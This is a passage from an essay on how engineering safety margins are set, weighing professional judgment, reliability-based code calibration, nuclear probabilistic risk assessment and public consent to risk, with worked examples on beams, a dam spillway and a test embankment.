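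MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a society can lose such knowledge. Documents survive if enough people keep copies, but skills decay without practice and disappear if nobody trains a successor. The designers had already seen something like this during a voluntary three-year halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958. Some senior staff left, and designers came to rely more on computer programs. One veteran recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an underground test showed that designers had severely underestimated how aging affected many of the weapons.

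That episode supports the case for experience but also shows its limits, because the designers' judgment depended on regular tests that could prove them wrong. In 1993, with a permanent test ban in prospect, 22 current and retired members of Los Alamos met to discuss its future. One said it was "scary" that there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons, especially their own designs. Experienced designers doubted that their profession's judgment would stay reliable without tests.

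MacKenzie and Spinardi warned readers to take some of this testimony with "a pinch of salt". Part of it came from a campaign against a test ban, and some of it may have been self-justification by a group whose jobs were at risk. The American designers also worked mainly on highly refined weapons, in which small changes mattered more than in cruder ones.

### From knowledge to authority

These studies make it hard to deny that experts know things they have not written down. Defenders of professional judgment want to establish something further, that experts should decide how much safety to provide. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

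1. No design code can foresee every case.
2. Someone therefore has to see which rule applies and what the calculation leaves out.
3. Only practice teaches people to see this.
4. Practitioners should therefore set the margins.

The people who write codes accept that codes are incomplete. ASME states in the foreword to its *Recommended Guidelines for the Care of Power Boilers* (2023), part of its boiler code, that the code "cannot replace education, experience, and the use of engineering judgment". With a few exceptions, the code's rules do not reflect how particular fluids may damage a vessel in service, so the designer of an acid tank has to consider that separately. ASME leaves engineers discretion over what the code does not cover, but forbids them to use judgment to overrule a mandatory requirement.

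The claim that someone must notice what a calculation leaves out is also sound. Chad Morrison, a structural engineer writing for the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), points out that computer models show buildings in which everything is square and fits within a sixteenth of an inch. Builders cut pieces short and slot the bolt holes so that the parts will go together. If everything fitted perfectly, the structure could tear itself apart as it warmed and cooled. ASME holds engineers responsible for the technical assumptions in any program they use, and they can hardly take that responsibility without understanding what the program omits.

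Morrison's main example is a molasses tank in Boston that collapsed in January 1919, drowning 21 people. The owner had specified a safety factor of 3, but steel was scarce during the war and the fabricator used thinner plate. Investigators later put the real factor at about 1.8. The owner never had an architect, engineer or inspector examine the finished tank, so no one competent checked whether the steel met the specified safety factor.

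Yet the same case counts against the claim that *only* practitioners can see such things. Workers and neighbors with no engineering training noticed that the tank leaked and creaked, and they complained repeatedly, though it would have taken an engineer to work out how thin the margin had become. The owner dismissed them and had the tank painted brown to hide the leaks.

### How much of this knowledge people could write down

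A more general objection to the claim that only practice can teach judgment is that much "tacit" knowledge is merely unstated. Collins came to accept much of this. His 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain if they made the effort, but don't because they may be keeping it secret or may not realize a newcomer needs to hear it. The engineers who could not establish when and why ASME lowered its safety factor lacked this kind of knowledge, since the committee could have recorded its reasons where they would find them. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins wrote that much of what the TEA-laser builders knew had also been relational. A scientist could easily have written that the transformer mattered or that banister rail would do, which weakens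 the lesson people often draw from his first study.

More detailed writing did not remove the need for contact. One later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but when an American laboratory set out to follow it, the staff first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowing how to do something with the body, such as riding a bicycle or holding a welding torch steady. Collins thinks people could in principle make this explicit as well. Engineers did something close to this in one of Vincenti's historical cases. Around 1918, pilots could feel whether an airplane handled well but could not tell designers what to build. Over the next 25 years, engineers compared pilots' opinions with instrument readings and found measurable quantities that matched those opinions, such as how hard a pilot had to pull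 on the stick to produce a given acceleration. They then wrote these quantities into specifications.

Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a community and sharing its standards. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but Collins thinks it cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. He sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit by building step by step on present knowledge, though he does not rule out that someone will eventually find one.

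The division strengthens the case for asking professionals to explain themselves. Collins notes that all three kinds feel the same to a person who lacks them, so an outsider who hears "you need experience to understand this" cannot tell whether the knowledge is impossible to state or whether nobody has tried. A profession that asks for deference should have tried to state what it knows. It will never finish, because Collins thinks people can spell out relational knowledge only a bit at a time, and new cases keep producing more of it. Practitioners will therefore always know some useful things that are not yet written down. That justifies consulting them, at least where they see enough results to learn from, but it does not mean that people can learn these things only through practice.

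### How safe a thing is and how safe it should be

The argument is weakest in its final step, which goes from what practitioners know to who should set the margins. In the late 1980s, production plants sent one weapons laboratory 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking designers whether a nick, scratch or other defect in a part mattered. A designer could judge from experience whether a scratched part was likely to fail, but not how many failures the country should accept.

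Defenders can reasonably reply that much of a safety margin covers things nobody can calculate, such as poor workmanship and careless owners, and that people who have dealt with these for years are best placed to say how much to allow for them. Practitioners also know what a stronger part would cost and what else a designer could do with the money. Their knowledge is a good reason to let them draft the rules, and to be wary of anyone who wants to cut a margin without hearing from them.

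Experience does not settle how much protection is worth buying. Suppose two equally experienced engineers agree that a heavier beam would cut a building's chance of collapse from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 and add $5,000 to its price, but only one of them would pay for it. More time on building sites would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on how much the beam would reduce the risk and how much it would add to the price.

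Collins classes the baker's judgment of what is acceptable as a kind of tacit knowledge, but a baker learns what counts as an acceptable loaf partly from the people who eat the bread. Similarly, the engineers who wrote the handling specifications for airplanes worked out how to measure good handling, but they relied on pilots, who would have to fly the airplanes, to tell them which ones were satisfactory.

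## The case for stating the risk as a number

The two engineers who disagreed about the heavier beam at least knew what it would cost and how much it would reduce the risk. Few arguments about safety include such definite figures. When Hoover's committee called a floor load of 40 pounds "ample", a critic could disagree but had no estimate of the risk to check. Reliability analysts, who calculate how often structures and machines will fail, want engineers to provide that estimate.

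### Risks that the rules hide

Real structures, like the steel rods with a safety factor of 2, can obey the same rule and carry very different risks. Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell gave an example in a 1980 National Bureau of Standards report that proposed new load factors for American buildings. The weight of a structure squeezes its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, and the expected wind stretches one side of the base with a stress of 500, leaving a net pull of 100. The material can withstand a pull of 200, so the design appears to have a safety factor of 2. But if the wind load is 20 percent higher than expected, the wind's pull rises to 600, the net pull doubles to 200, and the material reaches its limit. Engineers have attributed the failure of cooling towers at Ferrybridge, England, to this problem.

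Ellingwood and colleagues also calculated the reliability index, the measure of safety introduced above, for many kinds of structural member that just met the codes of the late 1970s. The index ranged from 1.5 for some metal parts in tension to more than 7 for some brick walls. It could also differ between types of failure in the same concrete beam. Under ordinary floor loads, a beam with only the minimum reinforcement against shear (the diagonal cracking that can split a beam near its supports) had an index of about 2.8 for bending but 2.0 for shear. If a normal distribution holds, that beam was about nine times as likely to fail in shear as in bending. The concrete code of the time applied a slightly stricter strength factor to shear than to bending, so its committee presumably wanted shear failure to be the less likely of the two.

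A committee that can see both figures can require more steel against shear, perhaps allow a little less against bending, and get a safer beam for the same money. It could not have found that trade-off by reading the rules. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) notes that it is odd to calculate loads and stresses to within 0.01 percent and then add a margin of 50 to 100 percent.

### Calibrating a new code to an old one

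The analysts still needed to decide how high the index should be. They used code calibration, which runs as follows:

1. Take a range of members that just satisfy the existing code.
2. Estimate from tests and records how far real strengths and loads depart from the values in the code.
3. Calculate the reliability index of each member.
4. Choose a target index close to those of designs that engineers consider satisfactory.
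5. Find the load and strength factors that bring new designs as close as possible to the target.

As a simplified example of the last step, suppose an old rule requires steel beams to be 1.7 times as strong as the total load on them. Two beams each carry 100 units. The heavy beam carries 75 units of dead load (the weight of the structure) and 25 units of people, and the light beam carries 25 units of dead load and 75 of people. The rule requires a strength of 170 units for both.

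The 1980 report gives figures for how actual strengths and loads differ from the values used in design. Steel beams were on average 7 percent stronger than their code value, with a standard deviation of 13 percent of the average. Dead loads were 5 percent heavier than designers assumed, with a standard deviation of 10 percent. The heaviest load of people and furniture in 50 years was about what the proposed new load standard specified, but with a standard deviation of 25 percent. These figures give an index of 3.0 for the heavy beam and 2.7 for the light one, so the light beam is about three times as likely to fail.

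An analyst who wants to even out the risk might choose a target of 2.85, between the two. The heavy beam then needs a strength of about 163 and the light beam about 178. Two equations give the new factors:

75 × dead-load factor + 25 × live-load factor = 163

25 × dead-load factor + 75 × live-load factor = 178

The answers are about 1.56 for dead load and 1.85 for people. The beams are now equally safe, but their average strength has hardly changed, because the analyst took the target from the old designs.

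A real code covers far more kinds of member than it has factors, so no set of factors can hit the target everywhere. Ellingwood and colleagues chose factors that minimized the squared differences between the strength each member needed and the strength the new rule would give it. They gave more weight to common situations, using their own estimates of how common each one was. Their targets for the main types of load were:

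| Loads | Typical index for existing beams | Target | Chance of failure in 50 years at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity (dead load with people or snow) | 2.5 to 3.1 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| Gravity and wind | about 2 to 3 | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Gravity and earthquake | 1.5 to 2.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |

The last column assumes a normal distribution. It refers to a single member reaching the limit of its strength, which does not necessarily make the building collapse.

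### Old judgments in new numbers

The 1980 report adopted an index of 3.0 because engineers generally agreed that existing designs were satisfactory, and it aimed to keep new buildings "essentially the same, in an overall sense". It did not show that 3.0 was safe enough, so citing the calibrated code as proof that the old margins were right would be circular.

The profession's opinion also affected individual load factors. The calculations favored a factor of about 1.1 for dead load, but the report used 1.2 because engineers seemed unlikely to accept a factor as low as 1.1. The calculations also implied that designers could ignore the combination of snow and earthquake loads, which hardly ever coincide, but the report kept a small allowance for snow.

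Their treatment of earthquakes shows the uses and limits of calibration most clearly. Taken literally, the targets allow earthquakes to break a member about 30 times as often as gravity loads do. They suspected that the calculation exaggerated the difference because it ignored how neighboring members and walls share a load. They also observed that buildings did not seem to be suffering from the lower reliability. So they carried the lower targets over into the new code and called for a "profession-wide debate". Engineers could show that their wind and earthquake calculations overstated the danger, concede that gravity margins were too large, explain why a lower target was appropriate, or raise it. Engineers had no clear way to pose that choice before anyone calculated the indices.

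The American standard, ASCE 7, still has a target reliability index of 3.0 over 50 years for a member of an ordinary building if its failure would give warning and stay local. The target rises to 4.0 if failure would be sudden and spread widely, and to 4.5 for the same kind of failure in an essential building such as a hospital. These targets now cover wind as well as gravity loads. For earthquakes, the target at most sites is no more than a 1 percent chance that an ordinary building will collapse in 50 years.

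The Eurocode, Europe's common set of structural codes, recommends a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, 3.3 where a failure would do little harm, and 4.3 where it would do a great deal. At face value, an index of 3.8 means about 7 failures in 100,000, compared with 135 in 100,000 for an index of 3.0. This does not show that European buildings are almost 20 times as safe as American ones, because European and American engineers describe loads and strengths with different statistical models. Two indices are comparable only if engineers calculated them in much the same way.

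### What the Reactor Safety Study found

Code writers could calibrate against buildings that had stood for decades, but nuclear engineers in the early 1970s had only about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation, in which no core had melted. Regulators relied mainly on a list of accidents that engineers considered credible, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, and required each plant to withstand them.

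In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability of a serious accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's advisers, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The work took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. This kind of model lists the ways a system can fail and estimates the probability and consequences of each.

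Rasmussen's team drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backward to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the fault tree gives emergency cooling a 1 in 100 chance of failing. That path leads to a melted core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The analysts estimated the frequency of each path this way and added up the important ones.

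The total came to about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years for the 100 reactors expected in the country by 1980. The study said the true probability might be 5 times higher or lower. It left the question of whether the risk was acceptable to "a broader segment of society".

The most useful result was the ranking of the paths. Small leaks, human errors and "transients" (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down, such as a loss of outside power) contributed heavily to the risk. In one of the two reactors that the team analyzed in detail, the largest contributor was a weakness involving check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. Operators later dealt with the problem in the reactors that had it. Engineers can use a model to find such weaknesses even if its estimate of the total risk is badly wrong, provided it ranks the paths roughly correctly.

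### The error in the error bands

In 1977 the commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis, including some past critics and defenders of the study, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered the method sound and recommended that regulators use it more. They could not tell whether the study's estimate for a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated uncertainty, a factor of 5, was too small.

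In their most vivid example, the study needed the probability that three neighboring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three will fail 1 time in a trillion. If instead 1 percent of single failures have a cause that disables every rod, all three will fail 1 time in a million. Rasmussen's team did not know which assumption was closer to the truth, so it multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million. The reviewers found no good reason to prefer the first method, although the choice changed the answer by a factor of about 500, and wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

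They preferred a later analysis by the commission's staff, which started from a real failure. A German reactor's shutdown system had failed during a test, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years. If a failure like this goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, the system will not work about 6 of every 100,000 times it is needed. That rate was 4 to 5 times the study's own estimate for the whole system.

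Lewis and colleagues also objected that the study extended its results from two reactors to 98 others without widening the uncertainty. One of the two had an automatic pump shutoff that cut its calculated risk of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of 10, but many other reactors lacked one. Some omissions made the estimate too pessimistic, such as leaving out operators' ability to improvise during an accident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a reply written for the nuclear industry, concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bands were too narrow by a factor of 13. Critics and defenders therefore agreed that the study understated its uncertainty, but disagreed about the direction of its error.

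This dispute is some of the best evidence for stating risks as numbers. The reviewers could identify the exact step where the control-rod calculation went wrong, work out how much it mattered and propose something better. Nobody could have done the same with an engineer's statement that the rods were reliable enough. But a precise figure can also mislead people who would have been wary of a vague assurance. The study's summary presented its results with far more confidence than the calculations justified, and Lewis and colleagues found that people had misused it in debates about nuclear power.

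The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the criticisms in January 1979 and told its staff to be careful with such methods. According to a history by the commission, one official later recalled "a chilling effect on the staff". Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The valve caused the kind of small leak that the *Reactor Safety Study* had ranked as important and that Lewis and colleagues thought regulators and researchers had neglected. Official inquiries then called for more risk assessment.

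### Dangers without a probability

In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (2011), the philosophers Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson argue that engineers should keep safety factors even where they can calculate probabilities. They consider risk assessment particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure, but think that in most applications the uncertainties are too great for it to give an objective probability of failure. They regard safety factors as indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

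A bridge designer, for example, cannot calculate the chance of a kind of cracking that nobody has discovered. Extra steel may still protect the bridge, because it helps against almost anything that raises the load or weakens the metal. But it does nothing against other kinds of danger. Thicker pipes, likewise, would not have saved the reactor at Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the emergency cooling water.

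Some analysts reply that a model can include the unknown. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues add a probability that stands for unexpected loads, unknown failure modes and general errors, and use a form of cost-benefit analysis to choose how much spare structure to provide. The designer can then see how much the decision depends on that probability, but someone still has to choose the probability by judgment. Vrouwenvelder accepts in *Reliability based structural design* (2014) that reliability analysis can in principle handle every uncertainty, but notes that in practice engineers still depend on other safeguards, such as designing structures to survive local damage.

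A. N. Beal, a structural engineer, objects that people may use the calculations to reduce safety factors, which he compares to tiptoeing toward the edge of an "overgrown cliff". The first steps are safe, but nobody knows where the edge is. A building may go many years before it bears its full design load, and by then builders may have put up thousands more to the same standard.

Calibration answers part of this objection because it keeps the average margin close to the old one. But it also trims designs that appear stronger than they need to be. In the example above, the heavy beam loses about 4 percent of its strength, and Ellingwood and colleagues expected the real factors to be slightly less conservative where dead load dominated. If the model omits a danger peculiar to heavy structures, the good record of the old ones is weak evidence that the new ones are safe. Beal's argument is a reason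 to reduce factors slowly and watch the first buildings closely, but not to keep every existing factor forever, since some may leave a much larger margin than others.

### Mistakes that the index leaves out

As partial safety factors spread through European codes, Thorburn and MacArthur argued that too much emphasis on these factors hides the real danger, which is gross error in design or construction.

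For brick walls, the index can imply a failure rate far below the real one. Ellingwood and colleagues found that one type of wall had an index of 7.4 if an inspector had checked the work and 4.7 if not. On a normal distribution, 7.4 means one failure in about 15 trillion. That figure is not credible, because a builder is far more likely than that to leave out a tie or use the wrong mortar.

If gross errors cause most failures, refining the factors will not help much. Suppose that in 10,000 cases, the calculated risk accounts for 1 failure and gross errors cause another 10. Halving the calculated risk lowers the total from 11 to 10.5, while catching half the gross errors lowers it to 6.

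Nuclear analysts include human error in their models, but they may underestimate it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group critical of the nuclear industry, argues that plant risk assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. People can at least test this claim by comparing the assumed error rates with plant records.

### What evidence would settle it

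Analysts can rarely test a very low probability directly against records of major accidents. If no accident happens in a given number of years, they can be 95 percent confident that the annual rate is below about 3 divided by that number. To confirm a rate below 1 in 20,000, the nuclear industry would need some 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or 600 years with 100 reactors. Lewis and colleagues had about 300 reactor-years from the largest commercial reactors, enough to show only that the rate was below about 1 in 100.

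The disagreement therefore shifts to which records count. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison named after the study's report number, included US Navy reactors in one of its data sets and argued that the study could not have underestimated the chance of a core melt. Lewis and colleagues had doubted that naval experience applied to commercial plants. At the study's central estimate, the chance of at least one core melt in 500 reactor-years would be about 1 in 40, and at the top of its stated range about 1 in 8. An accident as early as Three Mile Island suggests that the estimate was too low, but one accident is weak evidence.

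Analysts can learn more by testing the parts of a model. They can compare predicted failure rates for valves, pumps and operators with the rates seen in service. They can also check whether accidents and near misses follow paths the model had listed. If most do, as the accident at Three Mile Island did, the case for relying on the model is stronger. If accidents keep following unlisted paths, Doorn and Hansson are right to want safety margins that do not depend on the list.

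For buildings, investigators could check whether members with a low calculated index fail more often in storms and earthquakes, and what share of collapses comes from gross error. They would also need to know how strong ordinary structures are. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that engineers rarely know the reserves of strength, because most structures never collapse and few people measure the stresses in them. Loading old buildings already due for demolition until they break would show engineers how close ordinary structures are to failure.

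## The case that acceptability is not a technical question

Suppose engineers loaded enough old buildings to failure to learn exactly how much reserve strength ordinary structures have. They still could not tell from the results whether tenants should pay for more strength or would rather have lower rents. Some critics of professional judgment conclude that this is a question of values rather than a technical one, and that engineers have no special standing to answer it.

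### Where the facts run out in the design of a dam

A design flood is the largest flood that a dam must pass safely. Suppose an irrigation district plans an earth dam above a village of 500 people. If water pours over the top, the dam will wash away and kill about 50 of them. The district's engineers have to choose the size of the spillway, the channel that carries floodwater past the dam. With a small spillway, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flood too large for it to handle. A large spillway cuts that chance to 1 in 10,000 but costs $20 million more.

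The engineers can estimate how often floods come, how an earth dam fails and how many villagers would escape. Over 100 years, the chance of a flood that destroys the dam is about 9.5 percent with the small spillway and 1 percent with the large one. At 50 deaths per failure, the expected number of deaths is 4.8 with the small spillway and 0.5 with the large one. The large spillway therefore prevents about 4.3 deaths, at a cost of about $4.7 million each.

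Hydrology cannot establish whether $4.7 million is a reasonable price, whether a death 80 years from now should count as much as one next year, or whether it is fair that the farmers get the water while the villagers face the danger. With the small spillway, each villager has about a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of dying in a dam failure. An engineer can explain that figure to the villagers, but her training does not make her a better judge than they are of whether they should accept the risk.

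### Who decides what the options are

The engineers in this example are comparing two spillways because the district hired them to design a dam. Fischhoff and colleagues point out that clients usually define the problem a professional works on, so "do not build it" is seldom among the options. An engineer who thinks the farmers should fix their leaking canals can say so or turn down the job, but the district is not paying her to study canals.

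The missing option matters because whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives. If lining the canals would supply as much water at the same cost without endangering anyone, neither spillway leaves an acceptable risk, however carefully the engineers size it.

In an example from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, analysts in the 1970s compared the risks of coal and nuclear power without considering whether the country could slow the growth in its demand for electricity. Even a comparison without errors could have missed this option, which some opponents of both coal and nuclear power preferred. People who calculate risks therefore face the same problem as those who rely on professional judgment, because clients set the questions for both.

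### Seven criteria for a way of deciding

Fischhoff and colleagues wanted any method for deciding on acceptable risk to be comprehensive, logically sound, practical, open to evaluation, politically acceptable, compatible with institutions and conducive to learning. They found that the main strengths of professional judgment are its practicality and its fit with existing institutions, and that a serious weakness is how little of the reasoning outsiders can see. The cases described so far support this assessment.

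The practicality of engineering rules is easy to underrate. A builder with a joist table can look up the size he needs in a minute, and building departments, insurers and engineering schools already organize their work around such rules.

The record on learning is mixed. ASME's committees revised their safety factor as steel and welds improved, but they left some engineers unsure of the reasons for earlier changes. People who do not know why a rule exists have trouble telling when it no longer holds.

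Professional judgment can be more comprehensive than a formal model, since an experienced engineer allows for careless owners and bad workmanship that no one has measured. But she also works within her client's question and her own training, and a dam designer may know very little about what losing a village does to the survivors. The logic of professional judgment is also harder to defend. Practitioners who balance many factors in their heads, as Hoover's committee did, may trade money against safety quite differently for floors than for walls. Ellingwood and colleagues found uneven reliability indices among members that just met the codes, which suggests that practitioners did make such inconsistent trade-offs.

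Political acceptability depends on the hazard. Hardly anyone protests against the 40-pound standard for floor loads, while people have fought over nuclear reactors for decades. But the lack of protest about floors is only weak evidence of approval, because most people don't know that a committee chose the figure.

Professional judgment does worst on openness to evaluation, the failing that matters most for an argument about values. When a committee calls a load "ample", outsiders cannot tell whether its members thought heavy crowds were rare or thought stronger floors were too expensive. A villager who objects to the small spillway has the same problem. He should look for a hydrologist if the designers thought large floods were rare, but argue with the district about money if they thought a bigger spillway was too expensive.

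### Risk, perception and consent

The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating the harm it may do, and evaluating whether that harm is acceptable. Experts in government and industry usually do all three. She objects to the "expert-judgment strategy", the assumption that experts see the actual risk while the public sees only a perceived one. Officials who assume this treat every disagreement as a mistake by the public and try to correct it with better public relations.

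Her best evidence comes from surveys. In one by Fischhoff and others, students and members of the League of Women Voters gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths among thirty activities, yet rated it the riskiest. They had not overestimated the number of deaths. By "risk" they also meant other things, such as how bad an accident would be. Harry Otway compared supporters and opponents of nuclear power and found no significant differences in their beliefs about its risks, but three in their beliefs about its benefits. This does not quite show that the dispute was about values, because one of the three was over whether nuclear power is economical, which is at least partly a matter of fact.

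Shrader-Frechette goes further and writes that "there are no risks except perceived risks". She argues that estimates often vary by a factor of 100 to a million, and that nobody can know a risk except through some theory. That is true of people's knowledge of risks, but it does not follow that the risks themselves exist only in perception. A spillway that is too small will fail at the same rate whatever the village believes about it. She accepts something close to this, since she holds that accident records can correct bad estimates and wants to keep quantified risk assessment. Her case for giving the public a say does not depend on the claim that all risks are perceived risks.

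The case rests mainly on a comparison with medicine. A surgeon knows far more than her patient about an operation, and the patient may badly misjudge the danger, but she has no right to consent for him. Shrader-Frechette argues that a society may likewise impose a hazard on people only if they have given free, informed consent and receive compensation. She adds that money alone does not make consent free. Medical ethics came to reject experiments on prisoners who had been promised early release, and she sees a similar pressure on desperate workers who take dangerous jobs because the pay is high.

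The comparison is imperfect because a patient who refuses surgery decides only for himself, while a villager who could veto the dam would be deciding for every farmer in the district. Shrader-Frechette's answer to this problem is negotiation. One of her examples is a dispute, which began in 1964, between the Environmental Protection Agency and five New York utilities whose power plants drew water from the Hudson River and killed striped bass. Biologists spent more than a decade and tens of millions of dollars without establishing the long-term effect on the fish. The parties still settled by agreeing on how much the utilities would do to limit the harm, partly through scheduled shutdowns.

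So people can sometimes agree on what to do while the facts remain uncertain. But the parties on the Hudson were organizations with lawyers and money, and a village may have neither. Negotiators also have to settle first whose consent counts. In Tennessee, a citizens' task force helped turn local opinion in favor of a federal plan to store nuclear waste, but the state government still opposed it, and Congress revoked the plan in 1987.

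### A rule that protects each person

In his 1994 article, Fischhoff proposed that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for *every* member of society. Cost-benefit analysis normally adds up everyone's gains and losses instead. Its defenders often argue that a project is worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. If the farmers gain $100 million from the dam and the villagers lose the equivalent of $10 million, the dam passes the cost-benefit test. It fails Fischhoff's test until the district does enough for the villagers that the benefits outweigh the risks for each of them, perhaps by building the larger spillway and supplying them with cheap water.

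Fischhoff does not want to give each villager a veto. People exposed to many technologies could not study them all, and people who knew that a project depended on their consent would have reason to demand far more than they thought the risk was worth. Some people are also so fearful, or so indifferent to danger, that no single policy could satisfy them. Fischhoff therefore asks what people with reasonable attitudes to risk would accept if nobody had a bargaining advantage. He compares this to eminent domain, under which a government may take land for a road if it pays a fair price.

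The procedure has two steps. First, a sample of citizens, sitting rather like a jury, works out general rules with help from interviewers:

- **Screening:** how small a risk must be before people would ignore it even if they got nothing in return.
- **Balancing:** how much benefit makes up for a larger risk.
- **Adjusting:** which exceptions fairness calls for, such as a "poverty premium" that raises the compensation due in poor communities, so that companies do not put hazards there just because the residents will settle for less.

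Citizens set the rules for what trade-offs experts must respect. Scientists and engineers then use their training to estimate the risks and benefits of a particular technology for the people it affects, and apply those rules.

Fischhoff admits that the details are sketchy. A regulator would still have to decide which attitudes count as reasonable and which concerns the law allows citizens to consider, and both decisions would affect who gets protection. He also warns that an analysis like this will worsen controversy if officials offer it as a substitute for an acceptable political process.

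### Values inside the estimates

Fischhoff hopes to settle every question of value in the first step, so that the second is purely technical. Defenders of professional judgment can reply that neither experts nor citizens can separate questions of value from technical ones so cleanly, and Shrader-Frechette's own examples support this reply.

In the 1980s scientists disagreed about the risk from methylene chloride, a paint-stripping solvent that caused cancer in mice but not in rats or hamsters. Dow Chemical used a model of how the body processes the solvent and put the annual risk of death from lifetime exposure at 3.7 in 100 million. Other scientists, who scaled up the animal results by a more conventional method, put it at 4.1 in a million, about 110 times higher. Only the higher figure reached the level at which the US government usually regulated. Because nobody knew how the solvent caused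 cancer, scientists could not show which model was right, and choosing a model came close to choosing the policy.

The dam's engineers would face the same difficulty. If they have 80 years of river records, two curves may fit the readings equally well but give very different sizes for a flood that comes once in 10,000 years. Choosing the lower curve saves the district money if it is right and endangers the village if it is wrong.

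Fischhoff would address some of this uncertainty by having the general standard specify how confident regulators must be, for example 95 percent certain that benefits outweigh risks. That works if scientists can say how likely each model is to be correct, which they could not do for methylene chloride. Shrader-Frechette would have the government pay for several assessments based on different assumptions and let the public see how the answer changes. She also argues that, when in doubt, regulators should prefer an error that costs producers money to one that harms the public.

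The reply therefore refutes a strict division of labor, but it does not help the experts much. If estimates contain value judgments, engineers who say they only supply facts are mistaken, and the people at risk have a reason to ask about the estimates as well as the final decision.

### Delegation and its limits

Another defense of professional judgment is that the public has already agreed to it through elected bodies. Legislatures and city councils know they lack engineers, so they delegate technical rules to people with the training, and they can take that power back at any time. Fischhoff doubts that elected representatives know what citizens want any better than professionals do. But representatives get their authority from voters' power to remove them, and voters cannot remove a code committee.

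This is a good reply to anyone who wants a public vote on every joist table. It is strongest where the people who bear the risk also pay for protection and get the benefit, as a family does with its own living-room floor. It is much weaker for the dam, if the farmers elect the district's board and the villagers live outside its boundary. It also depends on legislators knowing what they have delegated. A council can repeal a floor-load rule, but if it has seen no estimate of the danger, it has little reason to think it should.

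Participation also takes time and money, as Fischhoff accepts. Citizens who had to judge every hazard would have no time to judge any of them carefully. His panels would reduce the time and money needed by setting general rules that engineers could reuse. Leaving people out can also be expensive. According to Shrader-Frechette, about half the attempts to site oil refineries in the United States over a ten-year period failed because of public opposition, and Dow abandoned a petrochemical complex in California after spending $4.5 million on seeking approvals. Earlier consultation might not have saved these projects, though it might have ended some of them more cheaply. The time and money that participation takes are a sound reason to leave routine rules to committees, but they don't justify excluding a village from a decision about a dam above it.

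Professionals can also say, with some justification, that they did not seize this power. Politicians seldom specify how many deaths a spillway may risk, and a contractor cannot pour concrete until someone chooses the spillway's size. An engineer who makes that choice without political guidance has done nothing wrong, but the lack of guidance justifies only a provisional decision. She can make it easy to revise by recording what a larger spillway would have cost and how many deaths it would have prevented.

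Researchers could test how much the public loses by delegating. They could give code committees and randomly chosen panels of citizens the same decisions, from stair rails to spillways, with the same estimates of risk and cost. If the panels usually chose about the same margins, officials could reasonably leave most of these decisions to the committees. If the panels consistently wanted to spend more or less, that would be good evidence that the committees had been substituting their own values for the public's. If the panels disagreed with one another as much as with the engineers, there would be no settled public preference for the engineers to have missed, and it would matter more that whoever decided was accountable to the people at risk.

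## How accurate experts are about margins and rare failures

Code committees and citizen panels need sound estimates of the danger to choose sensibly between two spillways. Those estimates usually come from practitioners, who may misjudge both how close a design is to failure and how wrong they could be. The second mistake is often more dangerous, because an engineer who knows her estimate is rough can add strength to allow for it.

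### Seven experts and an embankment

A highway embankment about 40 feet high had stood on 120 feet of soft clay near Boston since 1968. According to *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay*, MIT and the state's public works department planned to pile more fill on one stretch in the summer of 1974 until it collapsed, to test methods of predicting when embankments fail.

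Seven acknowledged experts predicted how much extra fill it would take to make an embankment fail. Each also gave a range he considered 50 percent likely to contain the answer. Hynes and Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and Christian retells them in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (2007). The embankment failed after 18.7 feet of added fill, and the experts' average prediction was 15.6 feet. Christian considers this a good estimate because stability depends on the embankment's total height. The group was wrong by about 3 feet out of a total of 59, or 5 percent.

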